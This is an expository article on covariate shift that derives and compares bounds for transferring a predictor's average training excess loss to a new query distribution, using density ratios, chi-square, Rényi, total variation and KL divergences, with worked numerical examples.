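# Transferring average error bounds to new query distributions through density ratios

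## Average excess loss, changing query distributions and the density ratio

Developers usually report a learned predictor's average error on many inputs from one source, but in use the inputs often come from another. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) gives two examples. Lenders fit credit models to approved customers and then apply them to rejected applicants, and medical images vary between hospitals because equipment and protocols do. The density ratio compares how often each input occurs in training and in use. It can be used to convert a bound on the average error in training into a bound on the average error in use. Depending on the ratio, the second bound can be almost as good as the first or useless. Safety arguments for AI systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI predictor, need a step like this because people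 will ask these systems about things that rarely came up in training.

### Loss and excess loss on a single query

A predictor answers yes/no questions with a probability of "yes". A *query* $x$ is a question with any accompanying context. After training, the predictor is a fixed function of the query. The *training distribution* $P$ gives the probability $P(x)$ of each query during training, the *deployment distribution* $Q$ gives its probability $Q(x)$ in use, and the *density ratio* is $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. A query with $w(x)=10$ is ten times as likely in use as in training.

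A *loss* scores an answer once the true answer is known, and lower is better. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A probability of 0.99 on the true answer gives a loss of 0.01 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Zero-one loss, which only counts wrong answers, is much coarser. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs whose true chances of "yes" are 0.51 and 0.99. The best answer is the same for both inputs under zero-one loss, but the best forecasts differ under log loss.

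Even the best prediction has some expected loss when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a query describes a patient and asks whether the hospital will readmit them within a month, and 30% of patients with that description are readmitted. Predicting 10% gives an expected log loss of 0.76 nats, while predicting 30% gives 0.61, the lowest possible. The *excess loss* $\ell(x)$ is the predictor's expected loss on $x$ minus the lowest expected loss that any answer to $x$ could have, so it is never negative. For the 10% prediction, it is 0.15 nats. The mean of $\ell$ over the training distribution, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$, is the average training excess loss $\varepsilon$.

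For log loss the excess has a familiar form. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the correct probability of answer $y$ and $f(y\mid x)$ for the predicted one. The best possible answer is $\pi$ itself, so

$$\ell(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{1}{f(y\mid x)}-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{1}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{f(y\mid x)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence from the correct answer distribution to the predicted one. It can't go below zero: the logarithm is concave, so $\sum_y \pi\log(f/\pi)\le\log\sum_y f\le 0$. This also proves that $\pi$ is the best answer. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, makes the point that the inequality holds for every single $x$, so the correct answer distribution does at least as well as any other under whichever input distribution one cares to average over. (KL divergence can also measure how far $Q$ is from $P$. Here it compares two distributions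 over the answers to one query.)

The excess loss $\ell(x)$ can be arbitrarily large. If the true chance of "yes" is 0.3 and the predicted chance is $f$, the excess contains a term $0.3\log(1/f)$, which grows without limit as $f$ goes to zero. We can bound the excess by keeping every predicted probability inside $[\eta,1-\eta]$ for some small $\eta$. For a fixed prediction, the KL divergence is convex in the true probability, so it is largest when the true probability is 1 or 0, where it equals $\log(1/f)$ or $\log(1/(1-f))$ respectively. Neither exceeds $\log(1/\eta)$. This gives a *loss ceiling* $M=\log(1/\eta)$, which is 4.6 nats for $\eta=0.01$.

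The restriction can increase the log loss, but only slightly. In *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) mix each prediction with a reference answer, giving the reference a weight $\mu\le 1/2$. They show that mixing raises the log loss by at most $2\mu$, whatever the outcome. For yes/no questions with an even-odds reference, the mixed prediction lies in $[\mu/2,1-\mu/2]$, so $\eta=\mu/2$ and the extra loss is at most $4\eta$. At $\eta=0.01$ that is 0.04 nats, which could be much larger than the excess loss of a very good predictor. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this extra loss, and the ceiling grows only logarithmically in $1/\eta$. Taking $\eta=10^{-5}$ cuts the possible extra loss to 0.00004 nats and raises the ceiling only to 11.5.

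### The benchmark has to be the best answer to each query

Much of the statistical literature measures excess loss against a weaker benchmark, the best predictor in some class of models. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) do so in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They note that if the class contains the correct answer distribution (a *well-specified* model), the benchmark is that distribution and the excess loss is unchanged, and that otherwise the benchmark is the best fit available in the class. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023) instead takes the minimum over all functions, which amounts to using the best answer to every query.

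The choice matters because excess over the best member of a class can be negative on single queries. Suppose there are two queries, $a$ and $b$, each with training probability one half. The correct answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 on $a$ and 0.1 on $b$. The model class contains only predictors that assign "yes" the same probability on every query, and the best of these under $P$ assigns 0.5. Compared with that predictor, the one that assigns 0.6 has a loss 0.14 nats lower on $a$ and 0.18 nats higher on $b$, so its average excess over the best in class is only 0.02 nats.

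Suppose deployment consists of $b$ alone, so that $w(b)=2$ and no query is more than twice as common as in training. If excess losses were never negative, the average could at most double, to 0.04. Instead it rises to 0.18, because the negative excess loss on $a$ cancelled most of the error on $b$ in training, and $a$ is absent in deployment. Measured against the correct answers, the same predictor has an excess loss of 0.23 nats on $a$ and 0.55 on $b$, which averages 0.39 in training. The deployment value of 0.55 is well below twice that average.

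Van der Hoeven and colleagues describe a related cancellation across random training samples rather than across queries. A learner that may choose a predictor outside the class can sometimes beat the best predictor in the class, which makes its excess loss negative. These negative values keep the expected excess loss small even when the excess loss is large with appreciable probability.

The benchmark can also change with the distribution, because Lee and Ma define it as the best member of the class for each distribution. In the example, the best constant is 0.5 for $P$ and 0.1 for deployment on $b$ alone. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 therefore has zero excess loss in training but 0.37 nats in deployment, which no multiple of the training excess can bound. Lee and Ma avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming a well-specified model. Ge and colleagues prove that without such an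 assumption, ordinary maximum likelihood can choose the wrong member of the class however much training data it has, and the constant predictors are an example.

When we measure loss against the best answer, $\varepsilon$ includes any error due to what the model class cannot express, and computing it exactly requires knowing the correct answer distributions. With a finite set of answers, the lowest achievable log loss is never below zero, so we can use the average log loss as an upper bound on the average excess, though the bound is loose when many questions are truly uncertain.

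### Covariate shift

So far nothing connects the correct answers in training with the correct answers in use. The usual assumption, called *covariate shift*, is that queries may become more or less common but the answer distribution for each query stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which hospitals have different patient demographics but the same relation between symptoms and disease.

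Lee and Ma make a weaker assumption, requiring only that the mean answer to each query stays the same. This is enough for squared loss, because the excess loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean answer. The raw squared loss also includes the variance of the answer, which could still change. For yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", so the weaker assumption is equivalent to the full one.

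If correct answers change, $P$ and $Q$ no longer average the same function $\ell$. Consider the query "Is the bridge open?" During training the correct answer was "yes" with probability 0.99, and the predictor learned to predict 0.99. Then the bridge closes for repairs and the correct probability falls to 0.01. The excess loss on this query rises from zero to 4.5 nats. Even if people ask every question as often as before, so that $w(x)=1$ throughout, this loss increases, and a calculation with density ratios would show no shift.

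One fix is to put more context into the query. The answer distribution for "Is the bridge open on 3 May?" does not drift. But every question in deployment may then carry a date that no training query had, so its training probability is zero. Adding more context makes it easier to believe that a query's correct answer is stable, but it also reduces the overlap between training and deployment queries.

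### The change-of-measure identity

Under covariate shift, and with the predictor unchanged, $\ell(x)$ is the same number in training and in use. Suppose there are finitely many possible queries, and that $P(x)>0$ whenever $Q(x)>0$. Then every term of the deployment average can be multiplied and divided by $P(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell].$$

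The deployment average of the excess loss exactly equals the training average of the product of the excess loss and the density ratio. In a small example, the predictor receives only three questions, and the correct answer to each is "no".

| Query | $P(x)$ | $Q(x)$ | $w(x)$ | $\ell(x)$ | $P(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a fish? | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| Is 91 prime? | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.0090 |
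| Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin? | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0500 |

The training average is $\varepsilon=0.0158$ nats. The deployment average, which is the sum of the last column, is 0.0635 nats, about four times as large. The excess loss of 0.50 on the third question means that the predictor gives "no" a probability of only 0.61. This error accounts for a third of the training average but nearly four fifths of the deployment average.

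The condition on $P$ is essential. If some query has positive probability in use and none in training, its ratio has a zero in the denominator, and its excess loss doesn't enter $\varepsilon$, so the predictor could answer it as badly as the loss allows without changing the training average. When queries vary continuously, densities replace probabilities and the condition is that $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, meaning that any set of queries with zero probability in training also has zero probability in use. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, simply require the training density to be positive everywhere on the input domain.

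The density ratio $w$ can be large even where the training density is positive. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, give a simple example with gamma distributions on the positive numbers. The training density is $e^{-x}$ and the deployment density is $xe^{-x}$, so the ratio is $x$, which has no upper limit. The identity still holds, provided the averages exist.

The same identity appears in the literature in several notations. "Source" and "target" are common names for training and deployment, and Sugiyama and colleagues call the ratio the "importance". Lee and Ma use $P$ for training and $Q$ for deployment, as here, but *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) and the theoretical part of Sugiyama and colleagues' paper reverse the two letters.

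The name "covariate shift" goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Shimodaira studied how to fit a model when the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the population of interest, as happens in sample surveys and designed experiments. He found that the density ratio is the best weight for each observation if the model is misspecified and there is enough data, but that unweighted fitting is best if the model is correct. He derived the weight from the equation above, which he called the importance sampling identity.

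That identity was already half a century old. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) finds its classical form in a June 1949 report by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, one of a group of scientists studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. The method was to simulate particles more often in the regions that affected the answer most, then use the ratio to correct for the distortion. Kahn first called this quota sampling, and the physicist Gerald Goertzel suggested the name importance sampling. W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey statisticians had long used versions of the method.

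Kahn could choose the sampling distribution to suit the quantity he wanted, and he could evaluate that quantity at every point he sampled. The user of a trained predictor has less freedom, because training is over by the time the deployment queries arrive, and often only the average excess loss is known. In the three-question example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0158 might come entirely from the whale question, in which case the average excess loss would halve in deployment, or entirely from the warfarin question, in which case it would grow tenfold. We therefore need to know how large $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ can be when all we know about $\ell$ is that $\varepsilon$ is small.

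## Bounds on deployment loss from the density ratio

To bound the deployment average $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$, we need $\varepsilon$ and some information about the density ratio $w$. For most bounds, we also need the loss ceiling $M$. One number describing the ratio is often enough, though more detail gives a tighter bound.

We use the same example throughout. An assistant receives three types of query, and within each type, every query becomes more or less common by the same factor.

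| Query type | Training share | Deployment share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| Specialized | 0.0099 | 0.40 | 40.4 |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1000 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the ceiling is $M=1$. For any other $M$, the same numbers apply to $\varepsilon$ and the deployment average after dividing both by $M$.

### The largest ratio

Write $C$ for the supremum of $w(x)$ over all queries. Excess loss is never negative, so $w(x)\,\ell(x)\le C\,\ell(x)$ for every $x$. Averaging over $P$ gives

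$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le C\varepsilon.$$

This bound needs no loss ceiling and is proportional to the training excess $\varepsilon$. The proof is crude because it replaces every ratio by the largest one. In the example, $C=1000$, although 99% of training queries have a ratio of about 0.5. The bound is 1.0 at $\varepsilon=0.001$, which the loss ceiling already guarantees, and 0.10 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

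$C$ can be enormous even when the two distributions look similar. Suppose a query has 100 independent yes/no features, and each is present with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 in deployment. A query with all 100 features is $1.2^{100}$ times as likely in deployment as in training, so $C$ is about 83 million, even though such a query will almost never occur under either distribution.

For continuous queries, $C$ is often infinite. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the example of two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation and different means. But the mean of $w^2$ is finite for any two Gaussians where the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment one, which includes this example. This suggests a bound based on the mean of $w^2$ instead of the maximum of $w$.

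### The chi-square divergence

The mean of $w$ under $P$ is always 1, because the deployment probabilities sum to 1. The variance of $w$ under $P$ is the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=1+\chi^2.$$

The quantity $\sum_x P(x)w(x)^2$ equals $\sum_x Q(x)w(x)$, the mean of $w$ over deployment queries, so it never exceeds $C$. In the example it is $0.25+16.16+100\approx116.4$, where the 100 comes from the rare queries. With the 100 yes/no features it is $1.04^{100}\approx50$, while the largest ratio is 83 million.

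The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares. Applied to $w$ and $\ell$ it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]}.$$

Usually we know $\varepsilon$ and not the mean squared loss. But $\ell\le M$ implies $\ell^2\le M\ell$, so $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]\le M\varepsilon$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\sqrt{M(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}.$$

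In the example, this bound is 0.34 at $\varepsilon=0.001$, much better than the largest-ratio bound, but 0.108 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$, slightly worse. Because the bound depends on the square root of $\varepsilon$, training must reduce $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold to reduce the bound tenfold.

The factor $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ enters only in the last step, where we replaced the mean squared loss with $M\varepsilon$. Two predictors with the same $\varepsilon=0.001$ can have different Cauchy–Schwarz bounds before that step. If the first has an excess loss of 0.001 on every query, its mean squared loss is $10^{-6}$ and its bound is 0.011. If the second has a loss of 1 on one training query in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean squared loss is 0.001 and its bound is 0.34. If we know that the root mean squared loss is at most $k\varepsilon$ for a constant $k$, the bound becomes $k\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\varepsilon$,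 which is again proportional to $\varepsilon$.

For log loss, the mean square of the observed losses is an upper bound on the mean squared excess, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]$, because the observed loss on a query is non-negative and its expected value is at least $\ell(x)$. Like the corresponding bound on the average, this one can be loose.

The uncentred bound also behaves badly when there is no shift. If $Q=P$ then $\chi^2=0$, and the bound with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ is $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.03$, although the deployment average is exactly 0.001. Subtracting the means first repairs this. Because $w-1$ has mean zero under $P$,

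$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\varepsilon)],$$

and Cauchy–Schwarz now gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) lists this as the Chapman–Robbins inequality. If the loss is the same on every query, its variance is zero and the bound equals $\varepsilon$ whatever the shift. If we know only $\varepsilon$ and $M$, we can use $\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)\le\varepsilon(M-\varepsilon)$. For the three query types at $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is then 0.3406 instead of 0.3412, so centring hardly matters when $\chi^2$ is large.

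The uncentred chi-square bound depends on the ceiling, whereas the bound from the largest ratio does not. Lowering the smallest permitted probability $\eta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-5}$ multiplies the chi-square bound by about 1.6 at the same $\varepsilon$.

### Other moments of the ratio

Cauchy–Schwarz is one case of Hölder's inequality, which allows any power $\alpha>1$ of the ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell^{\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

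The power of $\ell$ on the right is larger than one. We can split it as $\ell\cdot\ell^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, which is at most $\ell\,M^{1/(\alpha-1)}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,M^{1/\alpha}\,\varepsilon^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) proved this inequality, with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*. At $\alpha=2$ it is the chi-square bound. As $\alpha \to \infty$, the first factor tends to $C$, the exponent of $M$ tends to zero and the exponent of $\varepsilon$ tends to one, which recovers the bound $C\varepsilon$.

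Raising $\alpha$ makes the bound fall faster with $\varepsilon$ but gives more weight to the largest ratios. For the three query types, $\alpha=3$ gives a bound of 0.47 at $\varepsilon=0.001$, which is worse than the chi-square bound. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ it gives 0.1002, which is better than the chi-square bound and almost equal to $C\varepsilon$. The best choice at $\varepsilon=0.001$ is $\alpha\approx1.7$, which gives 0.32. A user who knows several moments can take the smallest of the resulting bounds.

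Mansour and colleagues write the moment in terms of the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$, which is $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]$. Cortes and colleagues note that this divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. It tends to the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at 2, and tends to $\log C$ at infinity. In the example, these three values are 1.83, 4.76 and 6.91 nats.

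The moment bound can barely be improved if only the moment is known. For a predictor with zero-one error rate $\varepsilon$ and an upper limit $A$ on $\mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha]$, Mansour and colleagues construct a deployment distribution that respects the limit and has an error rate of $(A-1)^{1/\alpha}\varepsilon^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. The upper bound is the same expression with $A$ in place of $A-1$. For $\alpha=2$ and $A=116.4$, the two differ by less than half a percent. In the three-type example, though, we know all the ratios, and a bound that uses them can be much lower.

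They proved the inequality to handle several training sources, each with its own predictor. In earlier work they had found cases where every average with fixed weights is wrong half the time, even though each predictor makes no errors on its own source. They instead weight each predictor, query by query, according to how probable the query is under its source. For a convex loss, if every predictor has an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own source, the combination has an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on the corresponding mixture of sources. That mixture can then replace $P$ in the bound, with proportions chosen to bring it as close as possible to the deployment distribution. If the deployment distribution is itself a mixture of the sources, matching its proportions makes the ratio 1 everywhere, and the bound is $\varepsilon$. On artificial data from four Gaussians, the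 combination's error varied with the mixture proportions in the same way as the Rényi divergence did.

### Truncating the ratio

In the example, the rare queries determine $C$ and most of $\chi^2$, but they make up only a tenth of deployment. Even if the predictor got all of them completely wrong, they would add only 0.1 to the deployment average. A bound that treats the largest ratios separately can use this limit.

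Choose a threshold $\gamma\ge0$ and split the ratio into $\min(w,\gamma)$ and the remainder $(w-\gamma)_+$, which is $w-\gamma$ where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The first part never exceeds $\gamma$, so it contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. In the second part we replace $\ell$ by its ceiling:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\gamma\varepsilon+M\,\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\gamma)_+].$$

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, prove this bound for the probability of an event, that is, for a loss that is always 0 or 1. The argument above is their second proof, and it works unchanged for any loss between 0 and $M$. They compare the bound with the older strong converse lemma, which replaces $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\gamma)_+]$ with the deployment share of queries above the threshold, $Q(w>\gamma)$, which is larger by $\gamma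 P(w>\gamma)$.

Raising the threshold $\gamma$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta\varepsilon$ to the first term and removes about $\delta M P(w>\gamma)$ from the second. The best threshold is therefore the lowest $\gamma$ at which the share of training queries with a ratio above $\gamma$ is at most $\varepsilon/M$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ this is $\gamma=40.4$, because 1% of training queries have a ratio of at least 40.4 and only 0.01% have a higher one. The first term is then 0.040 and the second is $0.0001\times(1000-40.4)=0.096$, for a total of 0.136. The strong converse lemma gives 0.140.

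This is less than half the chi-square bound. With the best threshold, the truncated bound can't be worse than either of the first two. Setting $\gamma=C$ removes the second term and leaves $C\varepsilon$. For the chi-square bound, note that $(w-2\gamma)^2\ge0$ rearranges to $w-\gamma\le w^2/(4\gamma)$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\gamma\varepsilon+\frac{M(1+\chi^2)}{4\gamma},$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over $\gamma$ is exactly $\sqrt{M(1+\chi^2)\varepsilon}$. In fact some pattern of errors attains the best truncated bound, so nothing tighter follows from $\varepsilon$, $M$ and the ratios alone.

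The bound also requires us to know how the ratio is distributed above the threshold. When we don't know this, we can use the strong converse lemma instead. If we can identify a group of queries and are confident that every query outside it has a ratio of at most $\gamma$, the deployment average is at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ plus $M$ times the group's share of deployment queries. We don't need to know how large the ratios are inside the group.

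### Total variation

At $\gamma=1$ the second term of the truncated bound contains a familiar quantity. The mean of $(w-1)_+$ under $P$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference $|Q(A)-P(A)|$ over all sets $A$ of queries. So

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\varepsilon+M\cdot\mathrm{TV}.$$

Katsoulakis and colleagues give a version for quantities that can be positive or negative, with twice the largest absolute value in place of $M$. For a loss in $[0,M]$, subtracting $M/2$ first halves the largest absolute value and leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged.

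In the example, the total variation distance is 0.49, so the bound is 0.491 at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 0.4901 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Better training barely lowers the bound, because the total variation term does not depend on $\varepsilon$. That term is needed because the proof uses only the amount of probability that has moved, and all of it could carry the maximum loss.

Total variation is most useful when only a little probability has moved, even if it has moved to queries that never occur in training. Suppose 1% of deployment queries are of a kind with zero training probability. Then the change-of-measure identity fails, and the largest ratio, $\chi^2$ and the KL divergence are all infinite. But if the other 99% follow the training distribution, total variation is 0.01 and the deployment average is at most $\varepsilon+0.01M$. The truncated bound also still holds if we define its second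 term as $M$ times the largest value of $Q(A)-\gamma P(A)$ over all sets $A$ of queries. This definition agrees with the previous one whenever the density ratio exists.

### The KL divergence

The last bound uses $\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$. It rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, one half of which states that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\le\mathrm{KL}+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{g}]$$

for any function $g$ of the query for which the averages are finite. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the formula to an exercise in Kullback's 1959 book, for finite sets, and to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976 for the general setting. There is a short proof in *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors and the Moments* (2025). Define a new distribution $P_g$ by multiplying $P(x)$ by $e^{g(x)}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out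 the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P_g$ gives $\mathrm{KL}-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^g]$. A KL divergence is never negative, and the inequality follows.

Now take $g=c\,\ell$ for some $c>0$ and divide by $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{c\ell}]}{c}.$$

To get back to $\varepsilon$ we need an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{c\ell}]$. The exponential function is convex, so between 0 and $M$ it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints: $e^{c\ell}\le1+\frac{\ell}{M}(e^{cM}-1)$. Hence

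$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\frac{1}{c}\left[\mathrm{KL}+\log\!\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\big(e^{cM}-1\big)\right)\right].$$

Every positive $c$ gives a valid bound. A convenient choice when $\varepsilon<M$ is $c=\frac1M\log(M/\varepsilon)$, for which the second logarithm is less than $\log2$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le M\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log2}{\log(M/\varepsilon)}.$$

For the three query types, the simple bound is 0.37 at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 0.27 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Optimizing $c$ numerically lowers these to 0.36 and 0.26. The bound falls very slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases, because $\varepsilon$ appears only inside a logarithm. To halve the simple bound, training would have to reduce $\varepsilon/M$ to its square, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million.

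Liu, Fan and Gündüz state the version with a free $c$ for events. In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) show how to extend such results to any loss between 0 and 1. For each query, they draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and record an error if it is no larger than $\ell(x)$. The probability of an error is then the average loss, and the divergence between the two distributions doesn't change, because the extra number is drawn the same way under both. This method works for a family of divergences that includes $\chi^2$. For KL, it gives a simple form of the bound with the best $c$: the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with error probability $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ and the other with $\varepsilon$, is at most the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$.

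The KL bound is useful because a very large ratio affects it only through the ratio's logarithm. The rare queries add 100 to $1+\chi^2$ but only $0.1\times\log1000\approx0.69$ nats to KL. KL can also be finite when $\chi^2$ is infinite. For example, if the queries are numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian in training and from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 in deployment, $\chi^2$ is infinite, by the condition from Cortes and colleagues, while KL is only 0.22 nats. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the KL bound is then 0.067.

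We can do better still if we know more about the loss than its mean and ceiling. Katsoulakis and colleagues keep the term $\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{c\ell}]$ instead of replacing it by its worst case. They show that for small KL the resulting bound is approximately

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

They study physical systems of many particles, but the same scaling applies to queries with many independent parts. For $N$ parts with the same shift, KL is $N$ times its value for one part, while $1+\chi^2$ and $C$ are the $N$th powers of their values for one part. If the loss is an average over the parts, its variance shrinks like $1/N$, so the product of variance and KL under the root stays the same. The condition on the loss is essential, because if a predictor fails completely on one unusual combination of parts, its loss is not such an average and its variance need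 not shrink like $1/N$.

### Why the best bound depends on ε

The table gives the bounds for the three query types at four levels of training excess. Since losses can't exceed 1, entries of 1 or more are uninformative. For each column, the truncated bound uses the best threshold and the KL bound uses the best $c$.

| Bound | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ | $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | $\varepsilon=0.000001$ |
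|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Chi-square, uncentred | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Hölder, $\alpha=3$ | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Truncated ratio | 0.50 | 0.136 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| KL | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the total variation and KL bounds are useful, but the largest-ratio and chi-square bounds are not. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the order is reversed. The KL bound is tighter than the chi-square bound when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.0012, and the chi-square bound is tighter than the largest-ratio bound when $\varepsilon$ is above $M(1+\chi^2)/C^2$, which is about 0.00012 here.

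The rare queries explain the second crossing. They make up 0.0001 of training and have a loss of at most 1, so they can't contribute more than 0.0001 to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0.001$, at least nine tenths of the training loss must come from queries with a ratio of 40.4 or less, so multiplying all of it by 1000 greatly overestimates the deployment loss. Once $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 or lower, all the training loss could come from rare queries. The factor of 1000 is then correct for the worst case, and the chi-square bound is too high because it still contains a square root.

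The threshold also has to change with $\varepsilon$. If we kept $\gamma=40.4$ at $\varepsilon=0.000001$, the truncated bound would still be 0.096, because its second term assigns the maximum possible loss to every rare query. The rare queries can't all have that loss when $\varepsilon$ is this small, and the best threshold is 1000.

These figures assume that the ratio is constant within each type. Suppose instead that half of the rare queries never occur in deployment and the other half are twice as common there as the example assumes. The shares of the three types are unchanged, but $C$ is now 2000 and $1+\chi^2$ is 216. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the largest-ratio bound doubles to 0.20 and the chi-square bound rises to 0.147, while the truncated bound rises only from 0.100 to 0.102. In general, grouping queries can lower a divergence but never raise it. This is the data-processing inequality,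 from which Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive their results. A developer who computes $\chi^2$ or KL from the shares of broad topics may therefore underestimate the divergence, and the true deployment loss can then exceed the calculated bound.

The next table lists what a user needs to know for each inequality. All of them also assume covariate shift.

| Bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ | Required knowledge besides $\varepsilon$ | Dependence on $\varepsilon$ |
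|---|---|---|
| $C\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio | Proportional |
| $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]}$ | $\chi^2$ and mean squared loss | None directly; proportional if root mean squared loss is at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
| $\sqrt{M(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}$ | $\chi^2$ and loss ceiling | Square root |
| $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$ | $\chi^2$ and variance of the loss, or $\chi^2$ and loss ceiling | $\varepsilon$ plus a term that is at most of square-root order |
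| $(\mathbb{E}_P[w^\alpha])^{1/\alpha}M^{1/\alpha}\varepsilon^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ | One moment of the ratio, of order $\alpha>1$, and loss ceiling | Power $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ |
| $\gamma\varepsilon+M\,\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\gamma)_+]$ | Distribution of the ratio above $\gamma$, and loss ceiling | Linear with a fixed remainder for each $\gamma$; the best $\gamma$ rises as $\varepsilon$ falls |
| $\varepsilon+M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ | Total variation distance and loss ceiling | Linear with a fixed remainder |
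| $M(\mathrm{KL}+\log2)/\log(M/\varepsilon)$ | KL divergence and loss ceiling | One over the logarithm of $M/\varepsilon$ |

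## Why the bounds grow when training mass is small

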